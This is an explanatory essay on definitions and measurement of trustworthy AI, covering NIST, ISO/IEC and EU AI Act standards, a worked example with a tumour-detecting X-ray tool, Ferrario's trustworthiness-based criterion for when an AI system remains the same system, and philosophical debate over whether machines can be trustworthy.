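NIST takes its definitions of reliability, accuracy, robustness and safety from the ISO/IEC vocabulary but, unlike ISO/IEC, includes fairness in its list. It treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and puts them at the base of its diagram, so an X-ray tool that can't find tumours is untrustworthy however well it protects privacy. The diagram shows accountability and transparency alongside all the other characteristics, because it is hard to tell whether an opaque system is accurate, secure or fair. NIST does not rank the remaining characteristics.

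NIST warns that these attributes can conflict. For example, developers can protect patients by adding random noise while training a model, so that nobody can recover an individual's data from it. NIST notes that such techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse. The X-ray tool would probably lose the most accuracy on rare tumours, because its training data contain few examples of them. Engineers can measure how much accuracy is lost at each level of privacy, but NIST acknowledges that this analysis doesn't settle which combination to choose. That choice depends on the values at stake, and NIST asks organisations to make it openly and justify it.

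NIST also leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. *Measure*, part of a NIST companion guide, tells organisations to document the characteristics they will not or cannot measure. This is sensible, since the alternative is to invent a number for something like accountability, but it means an organisation can follow the guide and still have little to report about some of the seven characteristics.

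NIST says that trustworthiness ranges across a spectrum and is only as strong as its weakest characteristics. It adds that the characteristics rarely all apply in one setting, so an assessor has to decide which ones count before looking for the weakest. Combining them into a single level is a separate problem. NIST is now revising its framework, and in 2025 the US government asked it to remove references to diversity, misinformation and climate change.

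### From robustness to a number

Engineers have tried to turn such lists into something they can test. *Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2023), a review for practitioners, discusses robustness, generalisation, explainability, transparency, reproducibility, fairness, privacy and accountability. It sorts robustness problems by where they start: in the data, as when a model is given unfamiliar images; in the algorithm, as when an attacker alters an image to fool the model; or in the wider system, as when someone gives a system for reading X-rays a file that isn't an X-ray.

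Kaur, Uslu and colleagues (2022) give a shorter list in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*: fairness, explainability, accountability, reliability and acceptance. Acceptance is a strange item for a product specification because it describes the users. It is better to treat it as a possible result of trustworthiness than as a part of it.

Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2024), working in the French industrial programme Confiance.ai, went further towards measurement by matching attributes of machine-learning systems with key performance indicators or assessment methods. Petrova, Kozhuharova and Mayer, in *Achieving AI Trustworthiness in Industry*, apply a similar idea to factories that aim for zero defects. Beyond the software, they count technical infrastructure, staff procedures and compliance with regulations as parts of a trustworthy system.

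Robustness is one of the easier attributes to measure, but the hospital still has several decisions to make. It must list the circumstances in which the X-ray tool should keep working, which might include a new scanner, patients who cannot stand upright, and a lower dose of radiation, which makes images noisier.

Suppose the hospital starts with the lower dose. It takes 400 archived images with confirmed tumours, adds the noise that a lower dose would cause, and runs the tool on both versions. The tool flags 372 of the original images (93%) and 352 of the noisy ones (88%). Whether it passes depends on the indicator:

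| Indicator | Threshold | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate on noisy images | At least 90% | 88% | Fail |
| Drop in detection rate | At most 5 percentage points | 5 points | Pass |

The drop is closer to the ISO/IEC definition, which concerns maintaining a level of performance. But a tool that found only 60% of tumours in both versions would score perfectly on that indicator. NIST's framework partly guards against this by making validity the base, so a hospital would reject such a tool before testing its robustness.

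The sample is also too small to settle whether the tool meets the 90% threshold. With 400 images, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate on noisy images runs from about 85% to 91%. The hospital needs a rule for such cases. The vendor would like the tool to pass unless the data clearly show that it fails, but a patient would probably want it to pass only if the data clearly show that it meets the threshold.

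A tool might also recognise that an image is too noisy and refer it to a radiologist. The tool itself wouldn't find more tumours, but fewer patients would go home with a false all-clear. ISO/IEC would count this under resilience, which includes degrading gracefully, while NIST counts limiting harm in unexpected settings as part of robustness. Two laboratories could therefore report different results for "robustness" after testing the same tool on the same images.

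Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, explain that to turn a figure like 88% into a claim about reliability, an engineer must define what counts as a failure, specify the operating envelope (the users, inputs and conditions for which the claim holds) and supply evidence. An average benchmark score lacks most of this and measures only what the system can do. A correct result should also count as a failure if the system reached it in an unacceptable way, such as by breaching privacy.

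They require a claim to be supported by results for the exact configuration in use. After a change to the model, a tool or the workflow, engineers must document the change and retest whatever it affects. If the hospital buys new scanners, its 400 images may no longer be useful evidence, even though the vendor hasn't changed the software. This gives engineers a practical reason to track versions without deciding whether the updated tool is still the same tool.

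### The European standards in late 2026

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, EU authorities presume that a product meets the relevant legal requirements if it complies with a harmonised standard, meaning one that the Commission requested and later listed in the EU's Official Journal. Anyone who disagrees has to show that the product doesn't meet them. For the AI Act, the Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including accuracy, robustness, transparency, logging and human oversight. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, are responsible for developing these standards, and their joint committee on AI is called JTC 21.

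The standards are late. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the committee missed an initial deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) let AI standards skip the final formal vote if a draft had already received a positive vote at the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment on it. They called this exceptional and temporary. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were missing. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as ranking job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

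By late October 2026, the EU had one harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the European Commission announced its listing in the Official Journal on 19 October. The standard covers the provider's quality management, meaning how the company organises and checks its work. The vendor of the X-ray tool can use the standard to show that it runs its business properly, but not that the tool finds tumours. An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, but the Commission considered its goals and definitions out of line with the Act.

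Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (July 2026), a Luxembourg overview, lists three parts of a planned series called "AI trustworthiness framework". They cover logging, transparency and human oversight, and all are still in development. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body, instead lists accuracy and robustness as the subject of Part 2. None of the main European drafts in the Luxembourg overview has robustness in its title, but one covers evaluating the accuracy of computer vision, which would be useful for the X-ray tool.

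The logging part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* went out for comment in May 2026. Despite its title, the framework does not include trustworthiness among its defined terms, but it does define traceability in a way an engineer can test. An authority or the provider should be able to verify from the logs that the system was operating in line with the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose.

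Providers still largely set their own thresholds. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a draft European standard that requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels. This omission is reasonable, because no single error rate could suit both a tumour detector and a system that sorts job applications. But a vendor could comply with the standard and still choose a lenient figure, as it could with ALTAI. The difference is that under the AI Act an authority can ask the vendor to defend its choice.

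Patients have little chance of influencing these choices while JTC 21 is writing the standards. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission told a complainant that the committee's minutes "cannot be shared broadly with the general public" for reasons of data protection and copyright. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more transparent. Transparency matters for a definition built on stakeholders' expectations because outsiders can hardly check whose expectations shaped a standard if they can't see who took part.

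### Four accounts compared

| | EU guidelines and Floridi | Jacovi and colleagues | NIST | ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is trustworthy? | The system, with its design, development and use | The model | The system in its social setting | Products, services, technology, data, information and organisations |
| What are the parts? | Three conditions, four principles and seven requirements | Contracts | Seven characteristics | An open list, with fifteen examples |
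| Who sets the norms? | The public, for Floridi; in practice, an expert group | Usually developers, who can draw on outside guidelines | Organisations, with advice from interested parties | Stakeholders, through their expectations |
| Is context inside the definition? | Partly: organisations select the questions relevant to their system | Yes: every contract includes a context | Yes: the balance depends on the context of use | Yes, in a note: the relevant characteristics vary |
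| Does it come in degrees? | The guidelines set no scale | No, for any one contract | Yes, it is a spectrum | The definition leaves this open |

The word "verifiable" in the ISO/IEC definition makes trustworthiness depend on evidence as well as capability. Suppose the X-ray tool finds 92% of tumours at a small clinic that keeps no record of what later happens to its patients. For Jacovi and colleagues, the tool is trustworthy with respect to a contract to find 90% of tumours, because it has that capability whether or not anyone can find out. It doesn't meet the ISO/IEC definition, because the clinic has no objective evidence of that capability. If the clinic starts following up its patients, the tool can become trustworthy in the ISO/IEC sense without any change to its software. A buyer has good reason to insist on evidence, but anyone who wants to use trustworthiness to identify a system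 should prefer a property that doesn't depend on the clinic's records.

The accounts also differ on whose norms decide whether a system is trustworthy. Suppose the hospital does sell the tool's scores to an insurer, which gets what it expected. If only the vendor and the insurer count as stakeholders, the tool meets the ISO/IEC definition. On Floridi's view, the tool is untrustworthy if the public has agreed that nobody should use medical images for this purpose. The ISO/IEC definition could give the same result if patients counted as stakeholders, but applying it would then require a way to rank their expectations against the insurer's.

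Jacovi and colleagues judge a model one contract at a time, while NIST considers the system as a whole. Suppose a version of the tool finds 96% of tumours in men and 86% in women, with equally many tumours in each group. It finds 91% overall, so it meets the 90% detection contract but breaks the fairness contract, which allows a gap of at most five points. Jacovi and colleagues can report both results without contradiction. NIST's remark about the weakest characteristic suggests a poor overall verdict if the hospital considers a ten-point gap unfair.

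Suppose an update closes the gap but lowers detection to 89% in both groups. The tool now meets the fairness contract but no longer meets the detection contract. On NIST's spectrum, it is slightly less accurate and much fairer, and may well be more trustworthy than before.

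## Trustworthiness as what makes a system the system it is

When an update makes the X-ray tool fairer but slightly less accurate, the hospital has to decide whether it still has the tool it bought. The hospital tested the original tool, trained its staff on it and told patients about its error rates, and it may have to do all of this again if the updated tool is a different one. Andrea Ferrario, a researcher at the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich, proposes a rule for deciding this in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Roughly, an AI system remains the same system as long as it does the same technical job, has the same contracts to keep, and keeps them equally well.

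Ferrario uses a system's trustworthiness to establish which system it is, whereas NIST, ISO/IEC, and Jacovi and colleagues take the system's identity for granted and assess how trustworthy it is.

### The doubt about artifacts

Following the philosopher E. J. Lowe, Ferrario holds that there is only one relation of identity, but that different kinds of things have different criteria for it. A criterion for a kind φ has the form

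x =φ y if and only if R(x, y),

where R is a relation that suits things of that kind. For sets, R is having the same members. R must always be an equivalence relation, which means that it is reflexive (everything has it to itself), symmetric (if x has it to y, then y has it to x) and transitive (if x has it to y, and y has it to z, then x has it to z).

People can't count things without a criterion for when two of them are the same. If three terminals in a hospital run the same program, we need such a criterion to say whether the hospital has one X-ray tool or three. Philosophers have drawn a stronger conclusion, which W. V. Quine put as "no entity without identity." If a supposed kind of thing has no clear criterion of identity, we have no good reason to count it among the things that exist.

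Many philosophers have thought that artifacts, meaning objects that people make for a purpose, fail this test. Under the simplest criterion, artifacts would count as the same only if they had exactly the same parts. A ship would then become a new ship whenever someone replaced a plank, and the X-ray tool would become a new tool whenever someone replaced a disk. A criterion that allows gradual replacement faces the puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, in which sailors replace every plank one by one and somebody builds a second ship from the old planks. Both ships have some claim to be the original.

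One could ignore the parts and ask only whether the function is the same. The philosopher David Wiggins objected that this lumps together things with little in common. *The fine-grained metaphysics of artifactual and biological functional kinds* (Carrara and Vermaas, 2008) describes his example of clocks, which can be made of different materials and work by radically different mechanisms. A cat has what Wiggins called a principle of activity, meaning law-like norms that govern how it comes into existence, continues and ceases to exist. He found no such principle for artifacts. A bicycle can lie in pieces for a week and be the same bicycle after someone reassembles it.

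Lowe was less pessimistic about complex machines. In a clock or a tractor, engineering principles determine how the parts work together, much as biological principles do in an organism. This suggests that a criterion for machines could combine their function with something about how they work.

### Function plus something else

Carrara and Vermaas call such a combination "function+", where the plus sign stands for whatever one adds to the function. They suggest adding two ideas from the study of engineering:

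- The operational principle is the way an artifact's parts combine to achieve its purpose. The wing of an aeroplane, for example, has a shape that produces lift when it meets the airstream at an angle.
- The normal configuration is the general shape and arrangement that people agree best embodies the operational principle. For cars, it is four wheels and a liquid-cooled engine at the front.

Two artifacts that share both have "technological identity", even if they differ physically. Two aeroplanes with different numbers of seats can meet this condition.

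Ferrario illustrates function+ with aeroplanes and rockets. Both fly, so both belong to the kind "flying artifact". But an aeroplane's wings get their lift from the surrounding air, while a rocket pushes itself forward by expelling gas. Their operational principles and configurations differ, so an aeroplane and a rocket can't be the same flying artifact.

By the same reasoning, two aeroplanes standing next to each other can be "identical" within their kind. Ferrario acknowledges some people will find this puzzling. In everyday language, people would say they are the same model.

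Ferrario also uses function+ for a somewhat different purpose than its inventors, Carrara and Vermaas, who use it to mark out kinds of artifacts. For them, technological identity tests whether experts would say that two artifacts work by the same principles, and they prefer a stricter test that requires the same physical make-up. They mainly conclude that functions divide artifacts very finely. On some accounts of function, two identical lengths of pipe in a chemical plant belong to different kinds if one carries fluid and the other holds the plant together. Ferrario instead uses technological identity as the criterion for when two members of a kind are the same.

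Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, also describes the plus sign as the social and normative setting in which people design and use an artifact, whereas the two additions in Carrara and Vermaas's paper are engineering concepts. This matters because norms such as fairness have an obvious place in a social setting, but not in an account of how a wing works.

### Techno-functions and nested kinds

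In Ferrario's theory, an AI system usually consists of both software and hardware, and its machine-learning models are only parts of it. The designers of all such systems need to retrain the models. Ferrario uses "retraining" broadly: it can mean training the same kind of model on new data, switching to a different kind of model, or changing the task, for instance from two categories to several. Sometimes the designers also have to add or remove devices or parts of the interface. If such changes belong to the nature of AI systems, a criterion of identity that requires a system to keep the same parts cannot work.

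To apply function+, Ferrario first needs to say what an AI system's function is. At the most general level, AI systems predict, recognise patterns or generate new data. This description is too broad to be useful, because it would put a program that predicts medical risks in the same kind as one that predicts which couples will get along. He compares this to classing chairs and tables together as four-legged objects that support other things.

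He therefore defines kinds by their techno-function, the technical task that designers intend a system to do. The basic formula is "to predict, recognise or generate X using Y". A credit-scoring system, for example, predicts a score using social, demographic and financial data. Each added detail narrows the kind, which produces a nested series φ₁ ⊃ φ₂ ⊃ φ₃ and so on, where each kind contains the next. For the X-ray tool, the series might be:

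- φ₁: systems that recognise disease using medical images
- φ₂: systems that recognise tumours using chest X-rays
- φ₃: systems that recognise tumours using chest X-rays and a neural network of a certain size

Ferrario allows a description at any of these levels, but the choice can affect whether the tool counts as the same system. If the vendor replaces the network with a larger one, the tool no longer belongs to φ₃, so it can't be the same φ₃ system as before, though it may still be the same φ₂ system. Anyone who asks whether the tool is the same therefore has to specify the kind first.

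In his 2026 paper, Ferrario also distinguishes a system's techno-function from its use-functions, which concern what users can do with it, and its social functions, which concern the roles it comes to play. A chatbot's techno-function is to generate text from prompts, even if somebody treats it as a therapist. Likewise, if the hospital sells the X-ray tool's scores to an insurer, the tool's techno-function is still to recognise tumours using chest X-rays.

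### Contracts in place of an operational principle

The other two parts of function+ are harder to find in AI systems. Ferrario argues that systems with the same techno-function have no universal operational principle, because what counts as working correctly depends on the norms and practices of the people who build and use them. These norms shape the design and can change during a system's life.

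AI systems usually don't have a normal configuration either, whereas electric kettles have one, or a few variations of one. Patents and industry standards cover some components, such as data storage, but many spam filters and sepsis predictors have no standard overall design. Services that largely automate model building make custom designs even more common.

Ferrario concludes that function+ doesn't apply to AI systems in its original form, and he uses trustworthiness to repair it. An operational principle consists of the rules by which an artifact's parts together achieve its purpose. An AI system's contracts specify what it must maintain to function correctly in its setting, and the full set of contracts it must keep is its trustworthiness profile. Ferrario therefore holds that trustworthiness "encodes" the operational principle. Patents typically state the operational principle of a machine,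 and contracts, with documents on how to evaluate them, do this for AI systems.

Ferrario accepts every configuration that fulfils the profile equally well, rather than a single normal configuration. Suppose a contract limits the false positive rate to 7.5% in every demographic group. Designers could meet it by changing the training data or by adjusting the model's outputs afterwards, and neither method is the one correct way. More detailed contracts would reduce the options, but Ferrario doubts that they could leave only one. To do so, a contract would have to prescribe everything from the statistical properties of the data to the choice of model, and nobody could then adapt the system to new conditions.

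| Part of function+ | For an aeroplane | For the X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| Function | To fly | Techno-function: to recognise tumours using chest X-rays |
| Operational principle | Wings at an angle to the airstream produce lift | Trustworthiness profile: the detection and fairness contracts |
| Normal configuration | The usual arrangement of wings, body and engines | Any configuration that keeps the contracts equally well |

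The middle row shows how much changes when Ferrario uses contracts in place of an operational principle. The principle of the wing explains how an aeroplane stays in the air, whereas a contract to flag 90% of tumours sets a standard without explaining how the tool meets it. Like an operational principle, a contract ties a system's parts to its purpose, but it allows far more variety in how the parts work.

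### From a profile to a level

Two tools can have the same contracts and keep them with very different success. Ferrario therefore gives each system a trustworthiness level τ(t), a number of at least zero that depends on how well the system maintains its various capabilities at time t. His simplest example is a toy system whose only contract is to maintain accuracy above 90%. Its level is

- τ(t) = 1 if accuracy at time t is at least 0.9
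- τ(t) = 0.5 if accuracy is at least 0.7 but below 0.9
- τ(t) = 0 otherwise.

A fall in accuracy from 0.96 to 0.91 leaves the level at 1, but a further fall to 0.89 lowers it to 0.5. The level stays at 0.5 between 0.89 and 0.71. The function therefore does more than show whether the system meets its contract. It also separates a system that falls short from one that is nearly useless, but it ignores differences within each step.

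In practice, levels tend to fall as conditions change, for example when new kinds of patients arrive or doctors introduce new treatments. The designers then retrain the models, and the level can jump back up. Retraining divides a system's life into intervals, with a possible jump in τ at the end of each.

Real systems have several contracts, so τ has to combine several measurements. Ferrario lets designers choose the formula and later recommends functions with a few plateaus, like the steps in the toy example.

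### The criterion in full

Let x(t₁) be system x as it is at time t₁, let y(t₂) be system y as it is at time t₂, and let τx and τy be their level functions. Ferrario's general criterion is that

x(t₁) =φ y(t₂)

if and only if

1. x(t₁) and y(t₂) both belong to the kind φ,
2. x(t₁) and y(t₂) have equal trustworthiness profiles, and
3. τx(t₁) = τy(t₂).

In words, two AI systems are the same system of a certain kind if they have the same techno-function, must keep the same contracts, and have equal levels of trustworthiness at the times in question. The criterion has two special forms:

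- Synchronic identity compares two systems at one time: x(t) =φ y(t) if and only if both belong to φ at t, their profiles are equal, and τx(t) = τy(t).
- Diachronic identity compares one system at two times: x(t₁) =φ x(t₂) if and only if x belongs to φ at both times, its profile is the same at both, and τx(t₁) = τx(t₂).

The general form also covers mixed comparisons, such as one hospital's copy today with another hospital's copy last year.

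Each condition can fail while the others hold. If the vendor turns the X-ray tool into a program that estimates the age of bones, the techno-function changes. If the vendor adds a fairness contract to a tool that had only a detection contract, the profile changes, so the result is a new system even if it handles every image as before. If accuracy falls from 0.92 to 0.86, the toy function gives a lower level, and the system doesn't persist even if nobody has changed the software.

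In his 2026 paper, Ferrario applies the criterion to a hospital's triage system and makes an exception to the condition on profiles for changes that the contracts already provided for. A vendor could therefore plan for a new fairness measure in the original contracts and introduce it later without creating a new system. The EU AI Act contains a similar exception for changes that a provider planned in advance.

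The condition on levels requires them to be equal but does not require them to be high. Under the toy function, tools with accuracies of 0.75 and 0.85 both have a level of 0.5. If their profiles and techno-functions also match, they are the same system, even though neither meets its contract.

### What has to be fixed beforehand

The 2025 criterion applies only to systems deployed at the same time, t₀. It therefore cannot be used to compare a copy of the X-ray tool installed at one hospital in March with a copy installed at another in June. Ferrario's 2026 restatement omits this restriction, which makes the criterion far more useful because hospitals rarely install their software on the same day. The restriction makes no difference to diachronic identity, because a single system has only one deployment date.

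Ferrario also assumes that both systems' contracts are equally detailed. Suppose one vendor promises that its tool is "reliable", while another promises that its tool will be available 99.9% of the time in any 30-day period and never down for more than ten minutes at a time. The second promise allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. The first doesn't specify how much downtime it allows, so nobody can tell whether the profiles are equal.

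The level functions must also have the same formulation. If one hospital uses the toy function and another uses accuracy itself as the level, two copies with an accuracy of 0.93 will have levels of 1 and 0.93. They would count as different systems only because the hospitals calculate the level differently.

Ferrario considers these assumptions reasonable where people already follow standard procedures, or where a policy could make them do so. They are easy to satisfy within one company or group of hospitals, but harder to satisfy across the European market while many of the technical standards are unfinished.

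### Equal levels, not close ones

Requiring exactly equal levels may seem excessive, since measurements fluctuate and a hospital wouldn't normally care about a difference of one hundredth. The obvious alternative is to allow a tolerance, so that two systems can be the same if their levels differ by at most 0.05.

Suppose three versions of a tool have trustworthiness levels of 0.80, 0.84 and 0.88 on a continuous scale, and two versions count as the same system if their levels differ by 0.04 but not if they differ by 0.08. Then version 1 is the same system as version 2, and version 2 is the same system as version 3, but version 1 is not the same system as version 3. This is a contradiction, because identity is transitive. Closeness in level isn't transitive, so it can't be a criterion of identity.

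Ferrario traces the problem to the triangle inequality, a basic property of distances. If two steps are each at most 0.05 long, their endpoints can be up to 0.10 apart, and the gap can keep growing with more steps. A tool's trustworthiness could fall from 0.80 to 0.40 in ten updates of 0.04 each, and after every update the vendor could truthfully say that the change was within the tolerance. Requiring equality avoids this because no update could then change the level at all.

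If τ is a step function, exact equality is also less demanding than it sounds. Under the toy function, accuracies of 0.91 and 0.95 both give a level of 1. The function sorts all possible accuracies into three non-overlapping groups, and belonging to the same group is transitive. As with a tolerance, small changes therefore usually make no difference, but even a tiny change alters the level if it crosses a boundary between groups. Accuracies of 0.899 and 0.901 give different levels, while 0.71 and 0.89 give the same one. Whoever sets the boundaries decides which changes in accuracy make a system count as a different one.

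Ferrario grants that more complicated conditions on the levels might also be transitive, but thinks they would lose their connection to function+. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026), a paper on how record systems decide that two records concern the same thing, summarises his later work. That work distinguishes equality of levels from three more demanding relations: one state of a system can be reached from another while preserving trustworthiness, each state can be reached from the other in this way, and the entire histories of two systems correspond. Two tools with equal levels today could therefore still fail to be the same in a stronger sense.

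### Bob's notebook and his cloud system

In one of Ferrario's examples, Bob builds two small systems that predict scores from a table of data. One runs on his own computer in a notebook, a document that combines text and program code, and the other runs on Google's servers. Both have the same techno-function, and their profiles contain only accuracy, because that is all Bob cares about. They are therefore the same system whenever their accuracy is equal, regardless of where they run.

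After a while, the notebook's accuracy begins to fall. Ferrario concludes that the notebook system after this point is never identical with the system before it. That is true if Bob uses accuracy itself as the level, but with the toy function the change comes later. Some invented figures show the difference:

| Month | Accuracy of the notebook | Accuracy of the cloud system | Same system if the level is accuracy itself? | Same system under the toy function? |
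|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.93 | 0.93 | Yes | Yes (both 1) |
| February | 0.91 | 0.93 | No | Yes (both 1) |
| March | 0.88 | 0.93 | No | No (0.5 and 1) |

The same figures determine whether the notebook is still the system it was in January. It is a different system by February if the level is accuracy itself, and by March under the toy function. Bob is the only user, so he can choose whichever function suits him. When a vendor and several hospitals are involved, they have to agree on one first.

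### A fracture tool at two hospitals

Ferrario's most realistic case is based on a problem from medical ethics. Hatherley and Sparrow (2022), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, examine medical systems that keep learning after a hospital installs them. At the time, regulators had approved only "locked" systems, which don't. An adaptive system changes over time, and if each copy learns from its own hospital's patients, two copies may eventually produce different results from the same data.

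In Ferrario's version, a company called Bone Breaks AI sells two hospitals a tool that detects small fractures in X-ray images, and both start using it on the same day. At first, the two copies have equal profiles and levels, so they are the same system. The first hospital retrains its copy often, on varied, carefully selected images, and evaluates it rigorously. The second retrains its copy less often, on fewer or less representative images, and checks the results poorly. After some time, the first copy is more accurate, reliable and robust than the second.

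Suppose accuracy is the only contract and the toy function gives the level. Both copies start with an accuracy of 0.92. After a year, the first has reached 0.94 and the second has fallen to 0.84. Their levels are now 1 and 0.5, so by this criterion they are no longer the same system. Only the first copy is still the system the company delivered, even though it has been retrained more than the second.

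This verdict matters to a patient who gets different results at the two hospitals. Her surgeon at the second hospital may tell her that both use the same tool, and the name on the licence is indeed the same, but the patient would be wrong to infer that the second result deserves as much confidence as the first. Hatherley and Sparrow note that doctors may similarly struggle to judge how much weight to give a system that is slightly different each time they encounter it, and that regulators might have to monitor every copy separately.

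Hatherley and Sparrow don't conclude that copies should always stay the same. Hospitals could keep them the same through federated learning, which trains every copy on what is learned from all the hospitals' data without moving the data out of each hospital. However, this may require expensive equipment, and a shared model may serve some groups of patients worse than one that has adapted to them. Ferrario's criterion can show that two copies have become different systems, but not whether the hospitals should prevent this.

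The two accounts also differ on when copies count as different. Hatherley and Sparrow hold that copies vary if they give different outputs for the same image, whereas Ferrario holds that copies can give different outputs for individual patients and still be one system, as long as their profiles and levels are equal. Some objections to his theory start from this point.

### The best case for the theory

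The theory handles ordinary maintenance well. Suppose the vendor of the X-ray tool retrains it every three months, and over two years its accuracy moves between 0.91 and 0.95. Under the same-parts criterion, the hospital is on its ninth tool after eight rounds of retraining, and has used none of them for more than three months. It has had one tool throughout under Ferrario's criterion, given the toy function and an unchanged profile. Hospitals need to think this way to monitor a tool over time, because a two-year record of errors is useful only if it all concerns the same tool.

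The theory is equally useful when a system's performance changes but its software stays the same. If new scanners reduce the X-ray tool's accuracy to 0.86, by Ferrario's criterion the hospital no longer has the tool it tested, even though the code hasn't changed.

In both cases, the criterion reflects what the people who depend on the tool care about. A patient cares whether the network is as likely to find her tumour as it would have been last year, not whether its parameters are the same. The profile can also include her other interests, such as fair treatment, if the people who write the contracts put them there. Two hospitals in countries with different norms may therefore have different systems even if they bought the same software, as Ferrario intends when he ties the identity of AI systems to the societies that use them.

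A doctor who asks whether she is using the same system as a month ago usually wants to know whether she can still trust it as much. She could find out by comparing the profiles and levels, but not the code, provided that someone has measured the right properties.

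## What norms add to reliability, and who sets them

Perhaps the right properties are only those that make the X-ray tool reliable, such as a steady detection rate. The fairness contract would then not count toward its trustworthiness, and Ferrario would be identifying systems by how reliably they work. Some philosophers hold that a machine can't be trustworthy in any sense beyond reliability. Others think that trustworthiness also includes norms, but they then have to say whose norms.

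### The case against trustworthy machines

A driver whose car doesn't start may be annoyed, but it would be odd for her to feel betrayed or demand an apology from the car. She could reasonably do both if her doctor misdiagnosed her through carelessness. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the philosophical debate, Durán and Pozzi (2025) use contrasts like this to explain why trust seems to be reliance plus an "extra factor".

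Philosophers disagree about what the extra factor is. On affective accounts, it is goodwill. A friend who keeps a secret only to avoid trouble is reliable, but one who keeps it because she cares is trustworthy. On normative accounts, it is an obligation. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley holds that we rely on people when we predict that they will do something, and trust them when we judge that they ought to do it. Machines seem to lack both, which gives the sceptics a simple argument:

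1. Something is trustworthy only if it has goodwill towards those who trust it, or obligations to them.
2. AI systems have neither.
3. Therefore, AI systems can't be trustworthy.

The sceptics mean that AI systems are neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, because the concept doesn't apply to them, just as weight doesn't apply to numbers.

A defender could drop the extra factor and describe trust as a rational bet that the machine will perform. The sceptic Mark Ryan argues that this is merely reliance. The defender must therefore either attribute human traits to machines or admit that "trustworthy" means "reliable". Ryan recommends speaking of "reliable AI" instead.

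Some sceptics also warn that calling AI trustworthy could have bad consequences. Durán and Pozzi report Joanna Bryson's argument that companies will use talk of trustworthy machines to shift blame for harm onto the machines. DeCamp and Tilburt fear that such talk will erode the deeper trust patients have in doctors, who may be less accurate than some AI systems.

An experiment could test these warnings. A researcher could describe the same missed tumour to two groups of people, telling one group that the vendor had advertised its tool as "trustworthy" and the other that the vendor had advertised it as "reliable". If the first group blamed the vendor less, that would support Bryson. But the first group might blame the vendor more, because "trustworthy" sounds like the bigger promise.

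The first premise is about what "trustworthy" means, so no experiment can test it. If trusting means accepting vulnerability to what a person or system does, the premise is false, because the X-ray patient can be vulnerable to a tool that has no feelings about her. If trust means the kind friends have in each other, the premise is plausible. People can use the word either way, but it matters more whether we lose anything of practical value by saying "reliable" instead.

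### Four attempts to supply the extra factor

Durán and Pozzi sort the replies to the sceptics into four groups. The boldest attributes a minimal kind of agency to machines. Georg Starke and colleagues use Bruno Latour's example of a Berlin key, which its owner can't remove from the lock without locking the door. The key helps to make people lock up, so Starke and colleagues consider it an agent in a weak sense, and argue that AI systems can be agents too. But this doesn't make the key answerable for anything, and Durán and Pozzi doubt that minimal agency can support the expectations people have of someone they trust.

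In earlier work with Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò, Ferrario defended a view of trust that requires neither goodwill nor obligations. A radiologist at first checks an AI tool's results and revises her opinion of it. Once she relies on it without checking, she has "simple trust" in it. Durán and Pozzi ask why mere reliance should require constant monitoring. People rely on lifts for years without inspecting the cables. Simple trust is also the radiologist's attitude, which she can have towards a bad tool, so we can't use it to explain what makes a tool trustworthy.

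The remaining replies move the obligation to people. Philip Nickel argues that doctors give a medical AI system limited authority over certain questions and expect it to work as it should, but that its developers are obliged to make it do so. Margit Sutrop holds that trust in AI is really trust in the people and institutions behind it. Durán and Pozzi object that developers can't always foresee what an adaptive system will do. That is true, but developers still have the obligation, just as a dog's owner has to answer for a bite they couldn't foresee. These replies resemble Jacovi and colleagues' account, in which the developer has the obligation and the model needs only the capability.

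Durán and Pozzi recommend that researchers deal with reliability before turning to moral trust. One approach they discuss, computational reliabilism, counts an algorithm as reliable if it produces scientifically valuable results more often than not. Evidence of reliability can come from technical tests, established scientific practice and debate among experts, so researchers don't have to look inside the algorithm.

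Taken literally, "more often than not" would count an X-ray tool as reliable if it classifies 51% of images correctly, which no hospital would accept. How many errors a hospital should accept depends on how bad a missed tumour is compared with a false alarm, which is a value judgment. Sceptics who replace "trustworthy" with "reliable" therefore still need norms for how reliable a system must be.

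### Obligations that come from functions

The philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp (2023) attack the sceptics' second premise. They deny that obligations require a mind. A heart is supposed to pump blood, and it malfunctions if it stops, although it never promised anybody anything. Simion and Kelp define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and they derive an AI system's obligations from two kinds of function:

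- A design function comes from the designer's intentions. Even an invention that never worked has one.
- An etiological function comes from a history of success. Knives have the function of cutting because earlier knives cut things, this benefited people, and the benefit helps to explain why there are still knives.

When a tool's design function conflicts with its etiological function, the etiological function takes priority. Simion and Kelp's account can therefore handle vendors who promise too little. Suppose a vendor designs an X-ray tool to ignore the most common tumours. The tool works as its designer intended, but tools of this type exist because they find tumours, so it fails to meet an obligation that its designer never accepted. Jacovi and colleagues need outside guidelines to reach the same conclusion.

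The account also gives a reason for including a property in a list of requirements or leaving it out. A credit-scoring system should be explainable, because applicants need to know why the bank rejected them in order to improve their scores. Simion and Kelp think that a diagnostic tool may need to explain much less to patients, who often couldn't follow a complicated diagnosis no matter how long the explanation was.

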